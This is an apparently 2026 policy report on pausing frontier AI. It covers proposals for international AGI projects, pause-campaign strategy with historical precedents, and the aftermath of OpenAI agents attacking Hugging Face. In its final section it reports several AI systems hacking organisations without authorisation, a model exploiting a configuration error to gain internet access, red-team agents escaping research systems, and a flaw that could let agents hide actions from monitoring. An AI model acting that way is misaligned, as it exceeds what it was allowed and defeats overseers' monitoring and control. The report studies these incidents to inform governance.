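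A project also has to deal with the companies that now build frontier models. The American Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone is worth about a trillion dollars. A law that only banned further frontier training might not count as taking property, but shareholders would probably sue. Anthropic's shareholders are now ordinary stock market investors. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (2026), the company repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Losing the right to build its next model would hurt them far more than that trade-off.

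Forethought's plan would not nationalise any company. Companies that won the project's contracts would get to work on larger models than they could afford themselves. Other companies could buy shares, but they would have to stop developing frontier AI, which would give them good reason to lobby against the plan. The project would also cost more the later it started. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and governments may be unwilling to spend that much, let alone ten times as much, on a single project.

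*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development to one or more companies, with people and governments around the world buying shares in them. The companies would operate under stronger internal controls and a framework set by their own government. The proposal is meant to reduce the risk of expropriation, and the paper argues that it would be more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat if AGI is near. It would be easier to start, since investors can already buy shares in Anthropic. But shared ownership doesn't by itself stop several companies from racing, so the proposal offers much less to people who want a pause.

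### Seizure and theft

A country that hosts the project's data centres could seize them. Forethought worries that the United States might do this once AGI exists, so it wants every founder's leaders to have access to the kill switches. It also proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing the key among the founders. A mathematical method called secret sharing can split a key so that any six of nine holders can reconstruct it, but any five learn nothing about it.

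These safeguards have gaps. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in its notes that the United States might not tolerate foreign kill switches. A milder version would give each founder some of the chips and the power to destroy only those. Splitting the encryption key protects a stored model better than one in use, because a model has to be decrypted to run.

Hausenloy and colleagues would put the consortium in a neutral country, and suggest Singapore because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore could host a modest research centre, but it would struggle to power a very large training run. A hundred thousand chips, roughly what GPT-6 Astra needed, would draw about 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Ten times as many chips would need about as much power as all of Singapore's data centres had in 2024. A small neutral country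 also couldn't defend the site against a great power that tried to seize it.

Members could steal the technology more quietly. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large secrets can be kept, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. That project kept its work from the public, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from such failures that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the international project little time for safety research.

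An online forum commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks it may be impossible to stop a multilateral project's technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the plan undesirable. That is probably too strong, since a thief would still need a huge number of chips to use the technology, and companies leak too. But a project that brought together scientists from rival countries would be an unusually good target for theft. Leaks of its safety research could also be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a leaked technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model would let others make the largest models much more powerful.

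### Countries left outside

Forethought accepts that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". It proposes a project led by the United States with its allies and leading Western companies, alongside separate institutions for inspection and for preventing the spread of dangerous AI.

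Allies alone can't make a project exclusive, because China could keep developing AI outside it and might well speed up. A pooled Western effort with training runs ten times the normal size would look to China like a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage projects of that kind. Forethought proposes making it worthwhile for countries to stay out peacefully by offering them trade, cheap access and a promise to respect their sovereignty. That might satisfy countries with no hope of building superintelligence themselves, but China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the project had succeeded.

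A Western project might still slow competition among American companies, and it might gain a large enough lead to stop briefly later. But it couldn't bring about a joint pause unless China joined, or at least stopped its own frontier training.

### Concentrated power and unsafe AI

Whether an international project would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. Forethought thinks a project run by several countries would be less likely than one run by the American government alone to let one leader use AI to become a dictator. The countries would fear one another and demand checks, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single person or country. But an international monopoly puts more power in one place than regulated private companies do. Several companies are competing now, so creating a project today would concentrate power. The case for it would be much stronger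 if the American government were about to take over AI development anyway.

A monopoly would have more time to be careful, but it might still build an AI that it couldn't control. A large bureaucracy could make bad decisions, and if its one team overlooked a flaw, there would be no independent developer at the same level to notice it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest up to nine coordinated laboratories with separate scientific direction, though this would make secrets harder to keep. The members of Forethought's proposed project would have invested huge sums and would be waiting for their profits, so the project could face much the same pressure as a company to release models early.

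PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* grants that centralisation would make AI easier to control, but objects that it "creates a single point of failure". PauseAI instead wants its treaty to stop everyone first. The result might be similar under the consortium, since it too would have to stop until it could prove its models safe. But the consortium would already have the scientists, the chips and the legal right to continue, so its members could end the pause by changing their minds.

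The Forethought proposal's author has also become less sure that a project is desirable. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will solve alignment because their customers want reliable products. If either is right, there is less reason to accept the dangers of a monopoly.

### Support for a project in 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to be trying to set up an exclusive project. Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but the main proposals before them would regulate companies or ban superintelligence.

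Forethought doesn't expect governments to adopt its plan in ordinary times. It wants a good design to be ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. Even then, reaching an agreement quickly enough would be a problem. Forethought's example of a quick agreement is Intelsat, which took two years to get from the American law to the first signatures, even though it involved a small group of friendly countries and a technology that threatened nobody. Two years is at least twice as long as Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

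## Preparing now to oppose a race later

Campaigners who see little chance of persuading today's governments to pause AI development can prepare now and press hardest once events have changed what politicians are willing to do. An open race between countries might have that effect, as might a warning incident (a visible harm or near miss involving AI that changes what the public or governments will support). The strategy is a bet that such a moment will come while a pause can still help, and that preparing now will let campaigners achieve more when it does.

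### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon made the classic argument for this kind of preparation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He wanted to know why Congress ignores an idea for years and then suddenly adopts it. After 247 interviews with people in and around the American government, he concluded that three things have to coincide. Officials must believe they face a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists must already have a solution that is practical and widely acceptable. And the public mood, an election or pressure from organised groups must make it worthwhile for politicians to act.

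Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period in which advocates can bring together a recognized problem, a proposed solution and favorable politics. The window closes when news coverage shifts to other subjects, when officials feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Politicians rarely have time to write a proposal from scratch, so they tend to take what is already available.

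American drug law shows that a prepared campaigner can win quickly after a disaster, but may not get the law he prepared. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 and wrote a bill to lower prices and make companies prove that their medicines worked. It made little progress until July 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly in Europe, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Congress passed the bill unanimously within three months, but without the parts meant to lower prices. The new law also didn't fit the problem very well, because thalidomide was unsafe and existing law already required medicines to be safe.

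A lasting pause would need policy windows in at least two countries, while Kingdon studied domestic policy in only one. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a window in Washington and an independent 20% chance of one in Beijing. Both countries would then have a window in the same year only 4% of the time. An incident that frightened both governments at once would make this much more likely.

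### What campaigners need to have ready

Preparation involves several kinds of work, and no single organisation does all of it:

| What to prepare | What it is for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised supporters | Showing politicians that voters care | PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, but its marches draw hundreds of people |
| Allies with other grievances | Adding numbers, money and experience | Nurses, climate groups and others back an American "freeze" campaign |
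| Draft laws and treaties | Giving officials something to adopt quickly | Several exist, including MIRI's treaty and the Sanders and Casar bill |
| Verification tools | Letting rivals check that a halt is real | Many proposals, few demonstrations |
| Contacts between rival countries | Making it possible to negotiate fast | The United States and China have agreed to hold talks |
| Agreed triggers | Settling in advance what calls for a halt | Proposals such as Wagman's, but no agreement |

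Campaigners give the least attention to triggers, events named in advance that would change someone's position, and these may deserve more. Without a trigger, people argue after each incident about whether it was serious enough, and they can get used to incidents one at a time. If a politician has publicly named an event that would change her mind and it then happens, she will find it harder to explain why she hasn't changed her position.

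Campaigners could also prepare to target the chip supply. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes an alternative to a treaty in which Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stops supplying the industry, either voluntarily or because a government forces it to. The Dutch government, for example, could force ASML to stop. Fewer parties would have to agree than for a treaty, but a small country would need a lot of courage to defy the United States, and existing chips would keep working.

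Allies are easier to find. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable, an American group that organised a walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), activists took part in 50 American cities and college campuses, though only about two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which have members and political experience that AI safety groups lack. Chow and Booth's *The People vs. AI* (2026) reports that nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists gathered in Virginia to oppose data centres.

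Allies who join a pause campaign over other grievances can leave once those grievances are addressed. One protester's sign at OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a company could satisfy that protester by cooling its chips differently. Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls for citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would bind the British government, but an assembly might vote for copyright payments and cheaper electricity instead of a pause. Pull The Plug still helped organise a march with PauseAI in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) estimates peak attendance at about 300, and quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd that they disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

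### PauseAI's plan and its record

PauseAI already asks for a pause, but its leaders expect to need a sudden political change to get one. Da Rui and Fournes set out the group's strategy in a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine an expert who persuades a member of the European Parliament that AI could be catastrophic. She believes him but does nothing, because none of her voters have asked her to act and an industry her government is courting doesn't want her to. They say something similar happened at their Brussels conference, where a member of the Parliament agreed with them but asked for more public support.

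They think a pause has five requirements:

1. Enough visible public support that leaders gain by signing an agreement.
2. A consensus among experts and officials that pausing is the responsible choice.
3. Political will in several major powers, so that staying out is unattractive.
4. Technical and legal plans that are ready to use.
5. The ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works mainly on public support, political will and readiness for a sudden event, and leaves the rest mostly to scientists and policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the "moment of the whirlwind", the writers Mark and Paul Engler's term for a surge of protest far beyond a movement's usual membership, rather than on Kingdon's theory. The practical advice is similar, because in both accounts the opportunity is brief and the organisation has to exist beforehand.

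They want to grow by having each organiser train others, who then start their own groups. Some research on social movements supports this approach. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who didn't more in their ties to other participants and their organising experience than in how strongly they believed. If AI campaigning works the same way, a frightening news story will produce many sympathisers but few dependable activists unless somebody introduces them to one another.

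By mid-2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. It had run a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended, and a campaign in which supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails to politicians. This is a lot of activity for the money, but none of it has changed a law. PauseAI came closest to a result after the conference, when Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested that Europe's code of practice might restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds.

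The plan had its first real test in the summer of 2026. Da Rui and Fournes had reported about 200 volunteer applications a month. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week when a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. That is about fifteen times the rate Da Rui and Fournes had reported. But PauseAI had said before the summer that newcomers were arriving faster than it could absorb them and that its money would run out in October, so it was poorly placed to pay for more organisers when the surge it had been waiting for came. On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street with "hundreds" of people, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), which doesn't suggest a crowd much bigger than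 February's.

### Criticism of PauseAI

Readers of the appeal suggested that others might end up using the political support PauseAI creates. One commenter relayed a scenario in which AI companies form a sham safety consortium, get it a say in which research may continue, and use it to stop everyone's research but their own. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railways, and some historians think the railways came to use it to limit competition. Da Rui replied that a precise demand and watchful members would make this harder. PauseAI can also stop any national group that abandons the shared message from using its name, but it can't stop a senator from citing public alarm in support of a weak bill.

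Members could also cause drift. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. This may make it difficult for the group to keep bringing every conversation with politicians back to extinction, as it tries to do.

Other critics worry about violence. In April 2026, after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, who thinks talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI forbids violence and breaks with anyone who advocates it, but it can't control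 people who leave. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how the founders of Stop AI met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Civil disobedience is very different from violence, but opponents have a strong incentive to blur the difference.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The closest precedent for opposing a race already under way is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and check that the other had stopped. People could understand the idea without technical knowledge of weapons, and more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982.

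That June, the campaign brought a huge crowd to New York. Solomon (2023), in *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation*, says that a million people came to Central Park, and a photo caption in the same article says 750,000. In the autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot. Congress was harder to win over:

| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
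| House of Representatives, August 1982 | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| House of Representatives, May 1983 | Passed, 278 to 149, after opponents weakened it |
| Senate, October 1983 | Rejected, 58 to 40 |

Even the resolution that passed the House only called on the president to negotiate a freeze. Later the same month, the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. The United States began deploying missiles in Western Europe that November. A year later, President Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the movement then shrank.

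Arms control followed anyway. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons, and in 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months, which President Clinton then extended. None of these was the freeze, but the 1987 treaty went further in one respect, because it removed missiles that a freeze would have left in place.

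Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that popular pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation, and Solomon, himself an activist, agrees. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), finds that Reagan hated nuclear weapons long before the campaign. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, or to the American military build-up.

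The timing partly supports both views. In April 1982, while the movement was growing fast, Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The campaign probably affected how he talked about nuclear weapons, and it made negotiating more attractive politically. But he had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the New York rally, and got his treaty only after Gorbachev took power, when the campaign was well past its peak. In Kingdon's terms, the campaign supplied public pressure, but when the policy window opened, the two leaders chose a different solution from the campaign's.

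The same years show how little one side's restraint may achieve. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Solomon reports that the Soviet pause lasted 19 months, during which the Americans carried out 25 tests. American newspapers called the pause propaganda. But it did allow a useful experiment in 1986, when a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with Soviet scientists to put earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. Governments had argued about inspections for decades, and the scientists showed that some kinds of inspection were possible. Campaigners for an AI pause could try something similar with data centres, if they found a company and a foreign partner willing to let them.

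In some ways, the comparison makes the AI campaign look easier than it would be. Everybody knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and limiting warheads took no product away from consumers. The arms race also left more time to act than an AI race may. Forsberg's proposal came 35 years after Hiroshima, and the treaty took another seven. Each extra warhead made the world somewhat more dangerous, but warheads could not build their own successors, as AI systems might.

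### Whether there would be enough time

AI companies already race in public, announcing their models and comparing scores, but the most dangerous stage of the race may be harder to see. A company could use its best model internally for months, and a government could take over a project and make it secret. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that governments usually base policy on past experience, and that nobody can learn from the experience of an AI takeover. This strategy therefore depends on smaller incidents happening first and on somebody reporting them.

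Governments would need time to act after the alarm, and the 1963 nuclear test ban gives a rough idea of how much. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban since 1958. In August 1962 the Western governments proposed a ban on all tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union refused. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to nuclear war. About nine months after the crisis, the three governments signed a treaty much like the rejected draft, and the final talks took less than two weeks.

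If an AI treaty also took nine months, and members then needed the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering chips, the halt would be in place about 13 months after the alarm. In Gan's example, the leading country needs 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, so an alarm at the start of that period would leave five months to spare. Without a draft or any earlier talks, governments might need about five years, as they did for the test ban from start to finish, which would be far too late.

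Thirteen months is optimistic for an AI pause, which would need inspectors from the start. The test ban went through quickly partly because it left out underground tests, for which the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The real period could also be much longer or shorter than Gan's 18 months. Still, the calculation shows why drafting treaties and testing inspection methods may be more urgent than recruiting, which can speed up after an alarm.

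Recruiting also has limits. To match even the lower estimate for the 1982 New York rally, AI marches would have to grow 2,500-fold from February's 300 people. If they doubled every six months, that would take between five and six years. They grew faster at first, from a few dozen people to 300 in about eight months. Growing tenfold every eight months, they would match the rally in a little over two years, but the London march in November drew fewer than the roughly 4,000 people expected at that rate. A sudden surge of public support might break the pattern, as it did for the Freeze, and small groups have sometimes influenced politicians without large crowds.

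A movement formed now also has to last until it is needed. The Freeze lost much of its energy when Reagan softened his language and the 1984 election went badly, even though the weapons were still there. AI campaigners who predict disaster within a few years will also look less credible with each year that passes without one.

Meanwhile, stopping AI development becomes harder. Da Rui and Fournes expect it to get much harder to act against AI companies once governments run infrastructure and defence on their systems. Better training methods will make forbidden work easier to hide, and published models can't be recalled. Supporters of a surgical pause would accept some of these drawbacks for better timing, but even they need the preparations to be finished before dangerous AI arrives.

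### Restraint or nationalism

A frightened public may demand that its own country get ahead. The Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 alarmed many Americans, and Congress responded by creating NASA and paying for more science teaching. Politicians also warned of a Soviet lead in missiles, the "missile gap", which turned out not to exist. The Cuban missile crisis frightened people at least as much, but it led to a test ban and a direct line between Washington and Moscow. One plausible reason for the difference is that the crisis made people see how much both sides could lose, while Sputnik drew their attention to what a rival could do.

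If this is right, a Chinese model suddenly overtaking the American ones would be a very bad time to ask for a pause, even though it would make the race more visible than ever. A much better time would be after an accident in which developers lost control of their own system. Campaigners can't choose which of these happens, and officials who come to fear China before they fear AI may end up in the "valley of doom".

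PauseAI's leaders list "West pauses, China wins" first among the ways their movement could fail. In response, they ask only for an international treaty and plan to set up groups in Asia, where in mid-2026 they had contacts but no organised presence. A mass movement like the British one would be hard to build in China, where the Communist Party restricts independent organising. Contacts between scientists may work better there, as they did in the Soviet Union.

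### Whether warnings feed the race

Some critics think that the people warning about AI are a large part of the reason for the race. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, points out that anyone who says AI will be immensely powerful is also telling ambitious people what to build. A lot of history supports this. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organization now called MIRI. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired OpenAI's founders, and that a charity worried about AI risk directed $30 million to the company in 2017. Anthropic's founders cited safety when they left OpenAI. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might speed AI up. He says that both thought it entirely plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the risk.

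He expects the same mistake with governments. He argues that an American government convinced that AI is the key to the future would fund and organise it for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) also accuses people who warn of extinction of speeding up AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a scientist who doubts that human-level AI is close, argues that exaggerated forecasts have already led the government to try to seize the technology.

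The history is convincing about how particular companies began, but it can't show that there would have been no race without them. Google and others had strong commercial reasons to develop AI, and some company would probably have discovered how useful large language models are. The argument for staying silent was also stronger in 2013, when few people believed in powerful AI. Today the companies themselves advertise its power to investors and ministers. If campaigners stayed silent, officials would still hear the sales pitch, but without the warning.

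The prediction about governments is harder to dismiss. Trump wants to encourage superintelligence, but he also calls the danger a hoax, so warnings are unlikely to have persuaded him. A president who believed superintelligence would be both powerful and dangerous might still order a crash programme to build it. Campaigners could reduce that risk by talking less about what superintelligence would do for its owner and more about why its owner might not be able to control it.

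Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems, and he would rather improve them. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agrees with some of his criticism but expects smaller disasters to come before any fatal one, so slower development would give people more time to respond to each. How well they used that time would depend partly on earlier preparation, so Landau-Taylor's pessimism about institutions is almost as strong a reason to prepare as not to.

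### Demanding a pause or something milder

Campaigners also disagree about what to ask for when the moment comes. Da Rui and Fournes treat a pause as a means to an end and say they would support a better measure if one appeared. But they think a movement can't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand". They also expect public support for a pause to help any serious safety law. After the Brussels conference, Benifei responded to people who wanted a pause by proposing something more modest, which is consistent with that expectation.

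Those who prefer milder demands think that a pause sounds extreme, invites the objection about China, and offers politicians nothing they can do this year. They argue that testing rules or a waiting period might pass, and would create an agency that could later do more. Some campaigns combine a pause with milder demands. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. It also asks the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe and pay for the harm they cause. A government could make companies pay for harm and say it had responded to the campaign, without pursuing a pause.

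California's experience supports both sides of the debate over whether modest proposals are worth pursuing. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill was far weaker than a pause, but several large AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it. Some advocates concluded that asking for little gains nothing, because the industry resists any binding rule. But a year later the governor signed the disclosure law now in force, which requires even less.

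A small victory can also end the public pressure for a larger one. The test ban of 1963 ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened parents, and public interest in disarmament fell sharply. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades. If an AI incident led to a law on audits and incident reports, voters might likewise feel that the government had dealt with the problem, and campaigners would have to wait for another incident. They could guard against this by asking for a milder law that includes a trigger, so that a specified test result or loss of control would halt training without a new vote in Congress. That demand is harder to put in a slogan than "Pause AI", but a politician could accept it before being convinced that the danger was real.

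## Whether alarming incidents make a pause possible: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents and no foreign rival was to blame, so this was close to the kind of incident that seems most likely to favour restraint. If a warning incident can make a pause possible, the actions of companies and governments over the following months should show some sign of it.

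### The attack and the incidents that came to light after it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei attributes this to luck and the agents' limited ability. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

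Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed an attack by its own model. On 18 September, Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to KTVU. Without that inquiry the incident might have stayed secret, and people can't react to warning incidents that companies don't disclose.

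These disclosures make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake. They also make it hard to isolate the attack's effects, because anyone who changed their mind in the autumn could have been reacting to any of several incidents.

### The employees' letter

By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The eventual total of 1,386 is large for an industry whose leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff by MIRI's estimate, though some signers may not be technical. The signers asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing AI, but none of them promised to stop anything.

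The letter's signers weren't asking for a pause either. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and only want to prevent much faster progress. If he is right, the US government could have done everything the signers asked without halting any training runs.

Opinion in the industry was already changing before the attack, so the attack only partly explains the letter. In June, two senior people at Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of a pause. Stanford professor Andrew Hall said at the time that a global pause would have seemed "totally non-credible" until recently, according to The Executive Brief. He attributed the change partly to an executive order and to OpenAI's proposal for stricter review of new models. Hall doubted that a pause would work for Chinese companies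 or for models that anyone can download. He thought companies might agree to something narrower, such as slowing the release of models to consumers while development continued.

### Amodei's three steps

The attack did clearly change what Amodei was willing to propose. In September he gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, and set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

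1. **Embedded evaluators.** Besides checking a company's safety practices, outsiders with near-employee access would help assess how it trains its models and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law stood in the way.
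3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic voluntarily committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei says evaluators have since begun work there. Evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, but they could make a later pause easier by giving companies evidence of each other's restraint.

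The companies have made no progress on the second step so far. They have no agreement on the pace of development, and several were sued just for endorsing Amodei's essay. The third step depends on governments, which have done little more than start talking.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

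OpenAI paused more activities in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and paused much of their internal use, but apparently left customers' existing models available. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, so the pause was 6% to 9% as long as one such run.

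While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some of them reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws they found and tightened its restrictions on internet access before it resumed training. This supports Amodei's view that researchers can learn a lot from a delay now that there are capable models to study.

But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*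 (2026). OpenAI also waited until 23 October to announce that training had resumed three weeks earlier. A rival that had agreed to pause until OpenAI resumed would have needed to know much sooner.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, adds that the company postponed its stock market listing. Cancelling a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the model still exists, and people who fear losing control of AI are at least as worried about what companies do with such models internally.

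### The United Nations and the White House accord

The annual meeting of the UN General Assembly began the day after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. A scientific panel backed by the UN warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents.

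None of these declarations obliges a company or government to do anything. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted every country to go further immediately. He called for licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to exclude companies from their markets if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A country with no AI industry could do this without American permission, and the companies would lose customers. But the exclusion could not stop training abroad, and a small country would probably lose more from it than the companies would.

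At the same meeting, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Later that month, he and six companies signed the White House accord, in which the companies promised internal and external reviews of their work. Signing was voluntary, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Press accounts mention no duty to stop training if a review goes badly. Amodei considers the accord similar to the first step in his essay, so at least one of his ideas reached the White House within weeks, but the parts that would slow companies down did not.

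### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September and agreed to hold talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

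The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in a speech in November. The US and China would be able to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, the talks were still expected, and neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place.

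It is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would trigger a warning through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to systems in either country, which would cover a similar attack on a Chinese company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and that focus might exclude the same attack. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. That binding rule would have some value of its own, but through the channel a government would only learn what had already gone wrong.

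The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must be involved in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both leaders keep to the agreement, it limits only how armed forces use AI, and companies can still train whatever they like.

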